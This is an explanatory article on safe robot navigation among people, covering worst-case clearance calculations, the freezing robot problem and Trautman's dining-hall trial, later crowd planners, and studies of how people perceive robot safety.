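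The last source of caution is the assumption that the robot will never learn more about the people around it. According to Hu, conventional safety filters assume this when they treat uncertainty about people as static. In his example, a self-driving car cannot tell at first whether someone crossing the road is on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian might move along the road at 2 m/s in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 m/s in one direction. If the robot in our own example had to allow for 8 m/s, its clearance would rise from 3.1 m to 10.3 m.

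A second or two of observation would probably show whether the person is a pedestrian or a rider. The robot could update the probability of each as it watches, and stop considering "rider" once its probability becomes very low. But if each safety check assumes that the robot will learn nothing more, the robot still slows down for a possibility it could rule out before it has to brake. *Deception Game* (2023) includes the robot's future learning in the safety analysis, and the resulting safety filters are less conservative in simulated driving.

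### From clearance to behaviour

The numbers in the example explain all three behaviours. The robot becomes slow because its permitted speed depends on the distance to the nearest person. It may drive towards someone 2 m ahead at no more than 0.64 m/s, and towards someone 1 m ahead at no more than 0.26 m/s. In the hall with one person per 10 m², its stopping point at 1 m/s would be clear only about one time in six. At 0.25 m/s, the discs are smaller and about 78 per cent of the floor is free, so the robot can keep moving slowly.

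Liu and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation. A robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s had to travel about 23 m through a hall where 25 or 60 pedestrians were walking in a loop. With 60 pedestrians, under the assumption that each could move at full speed in any direction, the robot averaged 0.25 m/s with the flow and 0.05 m/s against it. At the lower speed the trip took almost nine minutes. An assumption based on each pedestrian's current velocity and a limit on acceleration raised the averages to 0.92 and 0.15 m/s. No pedestrian touched a moving robot under either assumption. The simulated robot had nearly perfect tracking of everyone in the hall, so the gain would probably be smaller in a real hall.

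Robots become evasive when their planners try to avoid places where they would have to slow down. To pass a standing person at 1 m/s, the robot in the example must stay at least 2.4 m to one side. If the passage leaves only 1 m, it must slow to 0.3 m/s, and a longer route may well be faster. Planners for robot arms also accept longer paths to save time. *Spatio-Temporal Avoidance of Predicted Occupancy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) describes a planner that predicts where speed and separation monitoring will slow the arm and includes the delay when comparing paths. In *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022), a planner that minimised expected execution time, including such delays, chose paths about 30 per cent longer on average than a planner that ignored the person.

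A detour of this kind can look odd to the person being avoided. She sees a robot swing 2.4 m around her when there was plenty of room to pass, and if she steps aside, her reachable disc moves with her and the robot may change course again. Passive safety does not require the robot to back away, because a robot at rest already satisfies it. No controller could guarantee that the robot stays at least a metre from everyone at all times, since a person who can move at 2 m/s can always catch a robot that moves at 1 m/s.

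The robot in the example cannot move when people are closer than its minimum starting distance, as in a queue where they stand 30 cm away. Mitsch and colleagues calculated top speeds for several robots passing through a doorway with 25 cm to the nearest obstacle. One robot, which accelerated and braked at 1 m/s² and updated its decisions every 0.05 seconds, could pass at up to 0.61 m/s if the obstacles were stationary. If they could move at 1 m/s, its limit fell to 0.12 m/s. Another robot had stronger brakes but a slower controller, and its limit was zero when obstacles could move at 2 m/s. In dense crowds, such limits contribute to the freezing robot problem, in which a planner finds every path unsafe.

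### When stopping is not safe

The controller that Mitsch and colleagues verify lets the robot brake at any time, but requires it to pass a test before it accelerates or chooses a new curve. Braking never breaks the guarantee, because the robot always keeps enough room to stop and passive safety restricts it only while it is moving. A robot that never moved would therefore always satisfy the guarantee.

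Proving that a robot will reach its destination requires assuming more cooperation from people than proving passive safety does. A person with no restrictions on her behaviour could step into the robot's path, wait for it to find another, and then block that one too. Progress therefore can't be guaranteed under the worst-case human model that makes passive safety so robust. To prove that their robot can get across an intersection, Mitsch and colleagues had to assume that the other vehicle never drops below some minimum speed, since otherwise it could park there.

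Stopping can also cause harm, which passive safety does not account for. Suppose a delivery robot halts in a doorway during a fire alarm. The guarantee holds because the robot is at rest, but it obstructs people trying to leave. As they squeeze past, someone is always within 40 cm, so the robot is not allowed to move out of the way. A self-driving taxi that stalls in a traffic lane can also block an ambulance.

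A robot can also stop too close for a moving person to avoid it. Passive friendly safety rules this out, but requires more clearance. If the person in the example takes half a second to react and then slows at 2 m/s², she needs 2 m to stop. The robot's clearance then rises from 3.1 m to 5.1 m, so the stronger guarantee makes the robot even slower.

A legged robot may fall over if it freezes in mid-stride, so its fail-safe manoeuvre has to be a series of movements that keep it on its feet. Wang and colleagues describe learned safety filters that keep a four-legged robot upright while people pull hard on it. This robot's state has 36 variables, while exact methods can handle only about six, so formal guarantees are especially hard to obtain for robots that cannot rely on stopping.

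Stopping doesn't help a person who depends on the robot to keep going, such as a casualty being carried out of a burning building or a patient suspended above a hospital bed. In these cases the specification has to include the target the robot must reach as well as the failures it must avoid on the way. *Deception Game* uses this kind of specification, called reach-avoid. To reach its target, the robot may have to come closer to a person near the exit than passive safety would allow, so the designers have to decide whose risk matters more.

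### Exact caution and needless caution

For a robot that follows a fixed path, Fujii and Pham distinguish the caution that a safety guarantee requires from the caution that comes only from how engineers compute it. Before the robot moves, their method calculates the shortest time it would need to stop at any later point on the path, starting from each point and speed. While the robot is moving, the method calculates the earliest time each person or obstacle could reach each part of the path. It then picks the farthest stopping point that the robot can reach with no possible collision on the way, and moves the robot towards it as fast as possible.

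This is provably the fastest safe motion along the path. If the robot went any faster, some human movement that the assumptions allow would lead to a collision while the robot was still moving. Better programming therefore cannot speed the robot up further, although a different path or stronger brakes might.

Fujii and Pham compared their exact method with an earlier one in a simulation of two cars driving towards a moving wall. The cars had a top speed of 20 m/s and could brake at 100 m/s², so they needed at most 0.2 seconds to stop. The earlier method used a fixed stopping time, which the researchers set by hand to 0.55 seconds so that it would work at all speeds. The car using this method slowed gradually and stopped well before the wall arrived. The car using the exact method braked as hard as it could, stopped almost exactly as the gap closed, and reached its goal sooner.

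Other needless losses come from simplified formulas. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) calculates braking distance as the robot's full speed multiplied by its braking time. A robot that slows at a constant rate travels only half that far, so the rule would add 0.5 m to the clearance in our example. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) uses the robot's average speed while stopping and describes this as a slight departure from very conservative demands in the ISO specification. The average is exactly right for the braking phase if the deceleration is constant, but it would be too low for the delay before braking, when the robot is still moving at full speed.

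A coarse rule can also make the robot's motion rougher. The basic controller of Mitsch and colleagues brakes fully whenever full acceleration would be unsafe. In the example, full acceleration at 1 m/s² needs 3.74 m of clearance, whereas holding a steady speed needs 3.1 m. With 3.4 m available, the controller brakes fully even though the robot could safely hold its speed. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove the safety of a second version that checks the acceleration the robot intends to use, and they cite both comfort and efficiency as reasons to avoid extreme braking.

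But calculating exactly how cautious to be does not always make a robot gentler, or even faster over a whole journey. The car that did this in Fujii and Pham's simulation stopped at the last possible moment, which might frighten a person standing where the wall was. In five of the six scenarios that Liu and colleagues tested, a robot with a large fixed safety zone was faster than one that calculated its stopping distance from its current speed. They suspect this was because the fixed zone had an outer ring in which the robot only slowed down, while the other robot stopped whenever it detected a possible collision.

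### The case for assuming the worst

Injuries tend to happen when someone does something unusual, which is also when a model of typical behaviour is least reliable. Liu and colleagues checked their pedestrian model against 20,084 short samples of movement from 420 real pedestrians, and it covered 98.8 per cent of the samples. In 229 of the 241 samples it did not cover, the person moved faster than the assumed maximum of 2.0 m/s. In the other 12, the person changed direction more abruptly than the model allowed. These pedestrians were not near a robot and most would have been in no danger, but people who run or turn suddenly are the ones a robot is most likely to hit.

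Worst-case assumptions are also easy to inspect. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) lists its assumptions, including bounds on the error and delay in measuring the person, a bound on how far the robot strays from its intended movement, and a top speed of 1.6 m/s for any part of a human body approaching the robot. An inspector can check each of them with a stopwatch, a camera or a data sheet. A neural network that predicts where people will walk is much harder to inspect. Liu and colleagues report that most production robots still rely on certified laser scanners, mainly because it is hard to convince a safety body that software is safe, and it gets harder as the software becomes more complex.

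Any model of people narrower than the worst case might be wrong, and if it is, the safety guarantee can fail. Tian and colleagues want to make safety monitors less conservative, but they still have the robot return to assuming the full worst case when a person stops behaving as the model predicts. Fujii and Pham could have made their robot faster by using predictions of human movement, but they chose not to because hands can accelerate so suddenly.

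Caution also matters more around heavy machines. A 500 kg warehouse robot moving at 1 m/s has 200 times the kinetic energy of a 2.5 kg toy at the same speed. A ten-second wait for someone to pass is a small loss compared with a crushed foot. For this reason, Liu and colleagues reject methods that accept a small probability of collision, at least for heavier robots such as those that move goods in factories and warehouses.

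This defence justifies the exact worst case, but not the extra half metre added by a careless formula. It also doesn't settle what the worst case should be. A limit of 2.0 m/s covers walking but not running. To cover someone running at 5 m/s, the robot in the example would need 6.7 m of clearance instead of 3.1 m. Liu and colleagues suggest using their walking model where people can be required to walk, as in a closed production plant. The guarantee then depends partly on whether staff obey the rule against running.

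## Freezing in crowds and the role of cooperation

A robot can find every way forward unsafe even if its designers didn't assume worst-case behavior from people. Many planners for busy places predict where each person will probably walk, then look for a route that avoids those positions. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem, in which a robot using such a planner stops or makes needless detours once a crowd passes a certain level of complexity. People walk through the same crowds without much trouble, so a usable path normally exists.

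In his doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) set out a proof that better prediction cannot prevent robots from freezing. He then tested an alternative on a real robot in a student dining hall at lunchtime.

### Two explanations of freezing

One explanation for freezing is that the robot becomes too uncertain about where people will be. A common prediction method, the Kalman filter, can assume that a person keeps walking at roughly the same velocity, and its uncertainty grows with every step it predicts without a new measurement. If a planner knows a person's velocity with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in each direction, the circle that contains her with 95 per cent probability has a radius of 0.7 m after one second and 3.7 m after five, by which time the circles for a few people cover a room.

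Better predictions would solve the freezing problem if uncertainty were its only cause. Some researchers built more accurate models of how individuals walk. Others kept the predicted uncertainty as small as the sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would soon get new measurements and replan. Trautman accepts that this works in sparse crowds.

Trautman prefers another explanation, that these planners don't account for people making way. Suppose three people walk abreast towards a robot in a corridor 2.4 m wide. Each person is 50 cm across, so they leave four gaps of 22.5 cm, and the robot is 40 cm wide. A planner that predicts they will walk straight on finds no way through, however precise its predictions are. But if the person on the left moves 20 cm towards the wall and the one in the middle moves 15 cm the other way, a gap of 57.5 cm opens between them. He shows pedestrians doing this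 in a video filmed above a doorway at ETH Zurich, where a group walking shoulder to shoulder spreads out for someone coming the other way.

*Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) calls the older design "predict-then-act" and says nearly every study of robots among people before 2010 used it. The planner first predicts what people will do, then decides what the robot will do, and the decision never changes the prediction.

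### Why perfect prediction does not help

Trautman's proof concerns a planner that chooses the robot's path to minimise an expected cost:

$$J(f^R) = \int c\big(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n\big)\; p\big(f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z\big)\; df$$

Here *f*<sup>R</sup> is the robot's path, *f*<sup>1</sup> to *f*<sup>n</sup> are the paths of the *n* people, and *z* is everything the robot has observed. The cost *c* is the length of the robot's path plus a penalty for colliding with anyone.

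Now suppose the planner knows exactly where each person will walk. The integral disappears, and the cost becomes

$$J(f^R) = c\big(f^R, \bar{z}^1, \dots, \bar{z}^n\big)$$

where the barred terms are the people's true paths. The robot has to fit between paths that nothing it does can change. As more people enter a room of fixed size, they take up more of the free space, and Trautman concludes that the lowest possible cost rises without limit. Uncertainty spreads each person over more of the floor, so he argues that it can only make things worse. In a dense enough crowd, the planner must therefore fail however well it predicts.

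The argument depends on the room being bounded and time being limited. In an open square, the robot can go around the crowd, so it never has to take a path worse than the detour. Two paths can cross without a collision if the walkers reach the crossing at different times, so a robot that can wait indefinitely may be able to let the crowd pass.

Whether the robot freezes also depends on where the additional people walk. Adding a person never improves the robot's best path, but it doesn't always make it worse. If newcomers line up along the walls, for example, the middle of the room stays open. The best path keeps getting worse only if people spread out enough to block every route. A real room can also hold only so many people. The proof therefore shows that prediction alone fails above some density, but not what that density is.

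The cost can rise without limit only if every additional collision adds to it. If the penalty were the same for one collision as for ten, the cost could never exceed that of the shortest path plus one penalty. A high cost alone also doesn't make a robot stop. A planner that has to choose a path will take the lowest-cost one, even if it runs into people, unless a limit on risk rules it out or stopping costs less. In the proof, stopping isn't safe either, because people who take no account of the robot will walk into it. Stopping becomes the best option when the designers excuse contact with a robot at rest, as passive safety does. Otherwise, the lowest-cost option may be to move to the edge of the room.

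The claim about uncertainty is true only on average. If a person is equally likely to use either of two doors and chooses the robot's, the outcome is worse than the planner predicted. The conclusion still holds, because a planner given everyone's path does at least as well on average as one that has to predict those paths.

The proof assumes that people's paths do not depend on the robot. "Perfect knowledge" here means knowing where people would go if the robot had no effect on them, so it does not include knowing who would step aside. Without this assumption the proof no longer applies, although people can move aside only as far as the space around them allows.

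### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman's alternative treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path together. It starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. Each prediction is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole smooth curves, which he fitted to recorded walking paths. He then multiplies these predictions together and adds a term for interaction:

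$$p\big(f^R, f \mid z\big) = \frac{1}{Z}\ \psi\big(f^R, f\big)\ \prod_{i} p\big(f^i \mid z^i\big)$$

The product includes the robot, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The interaction term *ψ* lowers the probability of any set of paths on which two parties come close. For every pair at every moment it contributes the factor

$$1 - \alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

where *d* is the distance between them, *h* sets the size of the safety margin, and *α* sets the strength of the effect. With *α* at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if they are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of *h*, 0.87 at 2*h* and 0.99 at 3*h*.

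The robot plans by finding the most probable joint path for itself and the people around it. It takes the first step of its own part, observes what they do, and recalculates about ten times a second.

Suppose a robot and a woman are walking straight at each other. The robot's own prediction alone gives it a 50 per cent chance of going straight, a 30 per cent chance of moving aside by *h*, and a 20 per cent chance of moving aside by 2*h*. The robot initially gives equal probability to the woman going straight and to her moving aside by *h* in the other direction. Each combination's weight is the product of the two probabilities and the interaction factor. For simplicity, the example applies the factor only once, as they pass.

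| Robot | Woman | Weight at first | Weight once she seems 95% likely to go straight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Straight | Aside | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Aside by *h* | Straight | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| Aside by *h* | Aside | **0.130** | 0.013 |
| Aside by 2*h* | Straight | 0.087 | **0.165** |
| Aside by 2*h* | Aside | 0.099 | 0.010 |

At first, the most probable outcome is that the robot and the woman approaching it both move aside a little, so the robot begins a small sidestep. If she keeps coming, perhaps because she is looking at her phone, the robot's observations raise the probability that she will go straight. The robot then makes a wide sidestep to avoid her without relying on her to move.

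A planner could instead assume that people always yield to whatever path the robot chooses. The best path would then be a straight line to the goal, since the model would predict that everyone moves aside. Trautman warns that such a robot would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous. If a person failed to move, nothing in the model would make the planner change course, because the model doesn't include people who don't yield. The joint model predicts cooperation only until the evidence suggests otherwise.

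The correction works only if the evidence arrives in time for the robot to act on it. Trautman's robot had a top speed of 0.3 m/s and could stop in about half a second. A faster or heavier robot would have to decide much earlier whether someone was going to move.

The method is also more optimistic than Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which plans for the worst case. This method instead searches for the most plausible combination of the robot's and people's paths, so unlikely but dangerous behaviour has little influence on the plan.

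Trautman first tested the cooperative planner on ten cases from the ETH video. Given the start and goal of a real pedestrian, it took routes much like the pedestrian's. A non-cooperative planner took routes about 10% longer, mostly around the outside of the crowd, and in two cases still came closer to someone than Trautman's safe distance of 13 pixels, about a shoulder's width. The test favored the cooperative planner because the people in the video had already made room for the real pedestrian.

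### The dining-hall trial

For the live trial, Trautman ran a wheeled robot in Caltech's Chandler dining hall during lunch. It had to travel 6 m through the crowd between a buffet and a pizza counter. Signs warned people that a robot would be there, but they had no other instructions, and stereo cameras in the ceiling tracked them. People in a crowd tended to overlook the robot's smaller predecessor, so he gave this one a sun hat and a tablet for a face, about 1.2 m off the floor. At the busiest times the density approached 1 person/m², which he describes as shoulder to shoulder.

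He compared five ways of controlling the robot over 488 runs:

- The multiple-goal cooperative planner used interacting Gaussian processes and also predicted which food counters people were heading for.
- The single-goal cooperative planner left out the predictions about food counters.
- The non-cooperative planner predicted people's movements as well as the multiple-goal planner did, but expected no reaction to the robot.
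- The reactive planner drove in a straight line and chose the highest speed at which the predicted probability of a collision stayed below 0.3.
- Six human operators drove the robot by remote control.

Trautman followed the robot as a safety monitor and counted a run as unsafe if he had to make an emergency stop. He stopped the robot when it was within a metre of a person or a wall and a collision seemed imminent because one of the parties did not appear to be avoiding it. An "unsafe" run is therefore one in which he expected a collision, whether or not the robot hit or injured anyone.

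| Control | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, multiple goals | 108 | 19% unsafe |
| Cooperative, single goal | 89 | 28% unsafe |
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% unsafe |
| Reactive | 80 | No runs at average densities above 0.55 people/m² |
| Human operators | 85 | No emergency stops |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multiple-goal planner and more than twice as often as the single-goal planner, even though the single-goal planner was worse at predicting where individuals were going. Trautman concludes that modelling cooperation matters more than predicting individuals accurately, as one would expect from the proof.

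The threefold difference is partly due to the non-cooperative planner facing dense crowds more often. Of its 126 runs, 58 fell into the four densest groups in his charts, compared with 21 of the multiple-goal planner's 108. If the multiple-goal planner had faced the same mix of densities, about 32 per cent of its runs would have been unsafe, based on its failure rate at each density. The non-cooperative planner's rate would still be about twice as high.

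In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) report that the multiple-goal planner performed comparably with human operators at densities near 1 person/m², based on travel time in the runs the robot completed. The operators were much safer. In the two densest groups, Trautman had to stop all five of the multiple-goal planner's runs, and he acknowledges that every autonomous planner consistently failed above 0.8 people/m².

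The reactive planner failed in dense crowds by hardly moving until enough people had left. Trautman observed that people find a motionless robot hard to understand, because it might be switched off or waiting for them. When the cooperative robot could not move forward, it kept turning on the spot to look for a way through. One man noticed this and kept stepping round to stay in front of it, which the researchers came to call the "robot dance". He was only playing, but people can also take advantage of machines that give way, as some pedestrians do with self-driving cars.

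The non-cooperative planner's caution made it less safe. Because it planned as if no one would make room, the robot often crept along the walls and could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. Some of its emergency stops were therefore to avoid hitting a wall rather than a person. The cooperative planner sent the robot into the middle of the hall, where people saw it and moved.

The non-cooperative planner had no worst-case proof, so this does not show that provably safe robots are less safe than cooperative ones. It planned around the most probable path for each person and ignored everything else that person might do. A robot with a proof of passive safety would have stopped instead of creeping along a wall. It might have blocked people's way, but it would not have driven into them.

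The trial has other weaknesses as a test of safety. Trautman designed the cooperative planner and also decided when to stop each run, so his expectations could have influenced the count. He notes that his presence a few metres behind the robot probably affected how people reacted to it. He tried to behave the same way in every run, but if people made room partly because a man was following the robot, the robot might get less cooperation without him.

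### Later planners

Many later planners learn to move through crowds by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, usually in simulation. It receives rewards for reaching its goal and penalties for collisions. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, accept the argument that perfect prediction isn't enough and rely on a learned policy to coordinate the robot with people. They also point out that a robot can get stuck when a crowd hides the walls and corners it uses to work out where it is. Their robot then heads for a place with many recognisable features, which it can reach only if it hasn't frozen.

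*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) is designed to prevent freezing without relying on cooperation. It identifies the people who will move closer to the robot, predicts where they will be a moment later, and draws a boundary around those positions. If the robot is about to enter this "potential freezing zone", it turns away by a small angle or aims at the nearest person's current position, so that it passes behind that person after they have moved on.

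In simulated tests, one pedestrian walked straight at the robot from 3 or 4 m away and stopped in front of it. The robot never froze when using Frozone, but froze in 81 to 100 per cent of attempts with three other planners. This shows that some freezing comes from reacting too late, at least when there is room to go round. In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 60 per cent of attempts with Frozone, compared with 10 to 40 per cent with the others. Above 1 person/m², Frozone hands control to a learned policy. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues concede that no robot can completely avoid freezing without human cooperation.

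Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested much denser crowds, with up to 21 simulated pedestrians in a square 3 m across, or 2.33 people/m². Their training method penalises the robot for coming close to people, but reduces this penalty as the crowd around the robot thickens. The total penalty therefore does not grow just because more people are nearby, unlike the penalties in Trautman's proof. The method keeps the full penalty for collisions. At the highest density, the robot reached its goal without a collision in 86.4 per cent of runs, compared with 80.4 per cent when the proximity penalty stayed at full strength.

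The robot spent less than 1 per cent of its time frozen, but at the highest density, in roughly one run in eight, it collided with at least one simulated pedestrian before reaching its goal. It would be efficient in a hospital corridor, but no hospital would accept that collision rate. Zhang and colleagues compared it with optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a geometric method. ORCA froze more often and reached the goal without a collision in 74.8 per cent of runs, even though it was given everyone's exact position and velocity.

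Other recent planners try to use the crowd's own movement. In *HiCrowd*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the robot join a group of pedestrians going its way. They report less freezing than with other planners on recorded and synthetic crowds. In *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026) plan the order in which a robot visits several places so that it avoids congestion. This saves time when the robot has a choice of routes, but it does not help a robot already in the middle of a crowd.

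Freezing is therefore still an open problem. Zhu and colleagues call it a key issue for robots in dense crowds, and *TASC* (2026) still attributes it to planners that do not model how people make room. The low freezing rates reported in 2026 come from simulated or recorded crowds, and they depend on how the simulated people behave. If people always step aside, a learning robot may learn to barge through. To prevent this, *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) simulates people who avoid one another but never react to the robot, which also keeps the robot from learning to use cooperation. That robot also has much more space, with 20 people in 144 m².

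### What guarantee remains

A planner that assumes cooperation can still have a formal guarantee if cooperation means following an exact rule. Reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method related to ORCA, provably prevents collisions between robots that all choose their velocities in the same way. ORCA likewise assumes that each party does half of the avoiding. If a robot and a person need another 60 cm between their paths, the robot provides 30 cm and leaves the other 30 cm to the person. If she doesn't change course, the robot can provide half of the remaining distance at each update, but they keep getting closer in the meantime.

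Trautman tried reciprocal velocity obstacles in the dining hall and judged the method unsafe even with one pedestrian. The camera measurements were noisy, and the robot sometimes seemed not to respond to a person walking straight at it. The method's proof applies to robots that follow its rule, which the people in the dining hall were not doing.

Interacting Gaussian processes has no comparable guarantee. It treats close encounters as improbable but not impossible. It also uses random samples to approximate the most probable path, and considers only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The learned planners have measured success rates but no proofs. Zhang and colleagues' success rate of 86.4 per cent comes from 500 simulated runs and describes how their robot performs among pedestrians who behave like the simulated ones.

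Designers could add a safety filter to a cooperative planner. The dining-hall robot had an informal version, which stopped it moving forward whenever a collision seemed imminent. A filter with a worst-case human model would restore passive safety but bring back much of the freezing. For the example robot in the previous section, in a crowd of 1 person/m² scattered at random, the stopping point would be clear only about 8 per cent of the time even at 0.25 m/s. To keep the robot moving, designers would have to base the filter's proof on a more favourable assumption about people, such as a limit on how suddenly they change direction. The guarantee would then hold only while everyone nearby stayed within that limit.

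## How people judge whether a robot is safe

Trautman counted the dining hall runs in which he stopped the robot because he expected a collision. That count doesn't measure how safe the diners felt, so researchers have to measure people's feelings separately. Someone who stepped aside early may still have disliked the encounter, while the man who kept blocking the robot's way was enjoying himself.

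### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the perceived-safety part of the Godspeed series, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. After meeting a robot, a person rates her emotional state on three five-point scales, from anxious to relaxed, agitated to calm, and quiescent to surprised. She can answer in a few seconds, and researchers can compare her answers with those from many earlier experiments.

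Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025), in *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, criticise the Godspeed questions for covering little besides emotion. A worker may be calm next to a machine she knows could crush her hand, and the questionnaire would record that she feels safe. The questionnaire's third scale is also flawed, because a person who is pleasantly surprised gets a lower safety score.

Molan and colleagues define perceived danger as the expectation of harm from a real or imagined encounter. Their scale has 12 questions with six possible answers each, from "not at all" to "extremely". The questions fall into four groups:

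- Affective states: how nervous, anxious and stressed the person feels.
- Physical vulnerability: how exposed to injury she is, how severe an injury might be, and how likely the robot is to cause pain.
- Ominousness: how menacing, threatening and intimidating the robot is.
- Cognitive readiness: how alert, vigilant and cautious she is.

Molan and colleagues started with 22 questions, which 340 people answered while imagining themselves as the person in a video with a robot. The answers formed four groups but also rose and fell together, so researchers can average all 12 questions in the final scale or use one group alone. In further tests, one set of participants ranked three videos by danger and another ranked them by safety. The new scale predicted both rankings better than Godspeed did. However, all three videos came from the set that the team had used to choose its questions, and one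 showed a robot arm throwing a person out of a chair. The result may not hold for ordinary encounters, where differences in safety are subtler.

The researchers also tried the scale in person with 21 participants. A four-legged robot took a screwdriver from a board, walked towards the participant and dropped it about a metre in front of them. The researchers had explained the safeguards beforehand, including a limit on how far the robot could walk, which would stop it short of the participant. Participants still rated the robot as slightly more dangerous when it walked at 2 m/s than at 0.5 m/s, with averages of 2.37 and 2.09 out of 6.

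### Bodily signals and behaviour

Questionnaires summarize a whole encounter in a few numbers after it ends, while bodily signals can track it from moment to moment. Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2021), in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, had 27 young adults play a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 m tall. A wristband measured the time between their heartbeats and the electrical conductance of their skin, which increases when they sweat, and a camera filmed their faces. The researchers then trained programs to predict from these signals whether a participant's safety rating at that point was above or below their own average.

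The best program was right 79 per cent of the time using the wristband and 57 per cent using facial expressions, where guessing would be right half the time. The camera filmed from a corner of the room, which may have made facial expressions harder to measure. The wristband would probably be less accurate in everyday use. The researchers discarded the wristband data of 11 participants because of poor signals. They also tested the program on a quarter of the observations. Successive observations shared most of the same minute of data, so the test may have been easier than judging a new person.

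A bodily signal can also have several causes. In this experiment, the average heart rate was highest at the start of the game, when participants said they felt safest. Akalin and colleagues suggest that the novelty wore off as the game went on. Interpreting a fast heartbeat as fear would have led to the opposite conclusion from what participants reported.

Behaviour is just as easy to misread. *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*, a study by Haney, Ammons and Choi for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), tracked 56 adults in virtual reality as they walked down a warehouse aisle and loaded a box onto a mobile robot. The largest distance between person and robot averaged 2.43 m when the robot moved at 0.5 m/s, and 2.07 m at 1.0 or 1.5 m/s. The distance was probably greater at the slowest speed because participants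 walked faster than the robot and left it behind, rather than because the slowest robot frightened them most.

Stepping back is a clearer sign of unease, but people can do it only if they have room. In the quiz experiment, participants had to stay seated, and one said she felt trapped when the robot came close. Some pressed their wristband button hoping it would control the robot, and one pressed it seven times. The button had no effect on the robot, but pressing it is good evidence that they wanted more control.

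### Speed, path and size

Each participant in the NIOSH study completed 18 trials, covering every combination of three robot speeds, three shelf heights and two paths. On the straight path, the robot travelled down the aisle in view of the participant. On the curved path, both had to go round the end of a shelf. After each trial, participants rated their surprise and fear from 1 to 6.

Speed mattered only on the curved path. At 1.5 m/s, surprise ratings averaged 1.72 on the curved path and 1.28 on the straight one, and fear ratings averaged 1.29 and 1.05. At the two lower speeds, the path made no significant difference. Haney and colleagues think this is because people could see the robot better on the straight path, and they recommend straight approaches where the layout allows.

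Participants also trusted the robot most at the middle speed, 1.0 m/s, when it took the curved path. Haney and colleagues suggest that moderate speeds may suit shared work best, since participants found the robot less reliable and consistent when it moved too slowly or too fast. The evidence for this is weak, because the overall trust scores were close, at 91.6 out of 100 for 0.5 m/s and 92.9 for 1.0 m/s.

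Varying the height of the robot's shelf from 0.5 to 1.5 m had no effect on surprise, fear or trust. Earlier studies with physical robots found that people feel less safe when a taller robot approaches them. The participants may have been less wary because they were working with the robot, or because a virtual robot cannot hurt anyone. Haney and colleagues acknowledge that fear ratings this low leave little room for differences to appear, so the study cannot rule out an effect of height in a real warehouse.

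### Distance and the timing of avoidance

Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, studied workers' reactions to a real warehouse truck converted to drive itself. The participants were ten people who assembled or drove trucks for Still, the truck's manufacturer. Each worker stood in place while the truck approached at up to 1.6 m/s, slowed to 0.8 m/s and went round them on a close, medium or wide path. The workers squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened, squeezing harder to report a greater threat.

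In the real encounters, the workers used the trigger in 75 per cent of runs on the close path, 50 per cent on the medium path and 20 per cent on the wide one. They squeezed hardest around when the vehicle began to turn aside, a detail that a questionnaire at the end of the run would not have recorded. When the workers designed their own paths in virtual reality, they tended to choose the sideways distance of the medium path and the early turn of the wide one. They preferred the vehicle to pass at 1.5 to 2 m, measured to its centre, so the gap to its side was smaller.

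The study had only ten participants, nine of them men, so these numbers are only a rough indication. The same workers encountered the vehicle in virtual reality and rated it, on average, 0.7 points less safe on a five-point scale than in the real encounters. Haney and colleagues, by contrast, suspected that virtual reality had made participants in their own study feel too safe. Virtual reality may distort ratings in either direction, depending on the machine and the task.

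Two studies at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan looked at people who walk towards a robot in a corridor. Both measured the time to collision:

$$t = \frac{d}{v_{\text{closing}}}$$

Here *d* is the distance between robot and pedestrian, and *v*<sub>closing</sub> is how fast that distance is shrinking. If they are 4 m apart and the distance shrinks by 2 m every second, the time to collision, *t*, is 2 seconds. A robot that has already moved to one side has a longer time to collision than one heading straight for the pedestrian at the same speed.

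*Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) compared two automatic controllers. Both steer the robot as if people and walls were pushing it away, but one reacts to distance and the other to time to collision. In other trials, a person drove the robot by remote control at a steady 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. Pedestrians rated each encounter from 1 to 5.

| Control | Average closest distance | Median comfort | Median smoothness |
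|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, reacts to distance | 0.73 m | 3 | 4 |
| Automatic, reacts to time to collision | 0.99 m | 4 | 4 |
| Operator at 1.4 m/s | 0.95 m | 4 | 5 |
| Operator at 2.8 m/s | 1.02 m | 4 | 5 |

Pedestrians were more comfortable with the controller that reacted to time to collision than with the one that reacted to distance. But the first controller also kept the robot further away and drove it more slowly, so the effect of timing can't be separated from that of distance. The two operator-driven robots make a better comparison because they passed at almost the same distance. Pedestrians tended to rate the slower one as more comfortable, although the median ratings were equal.

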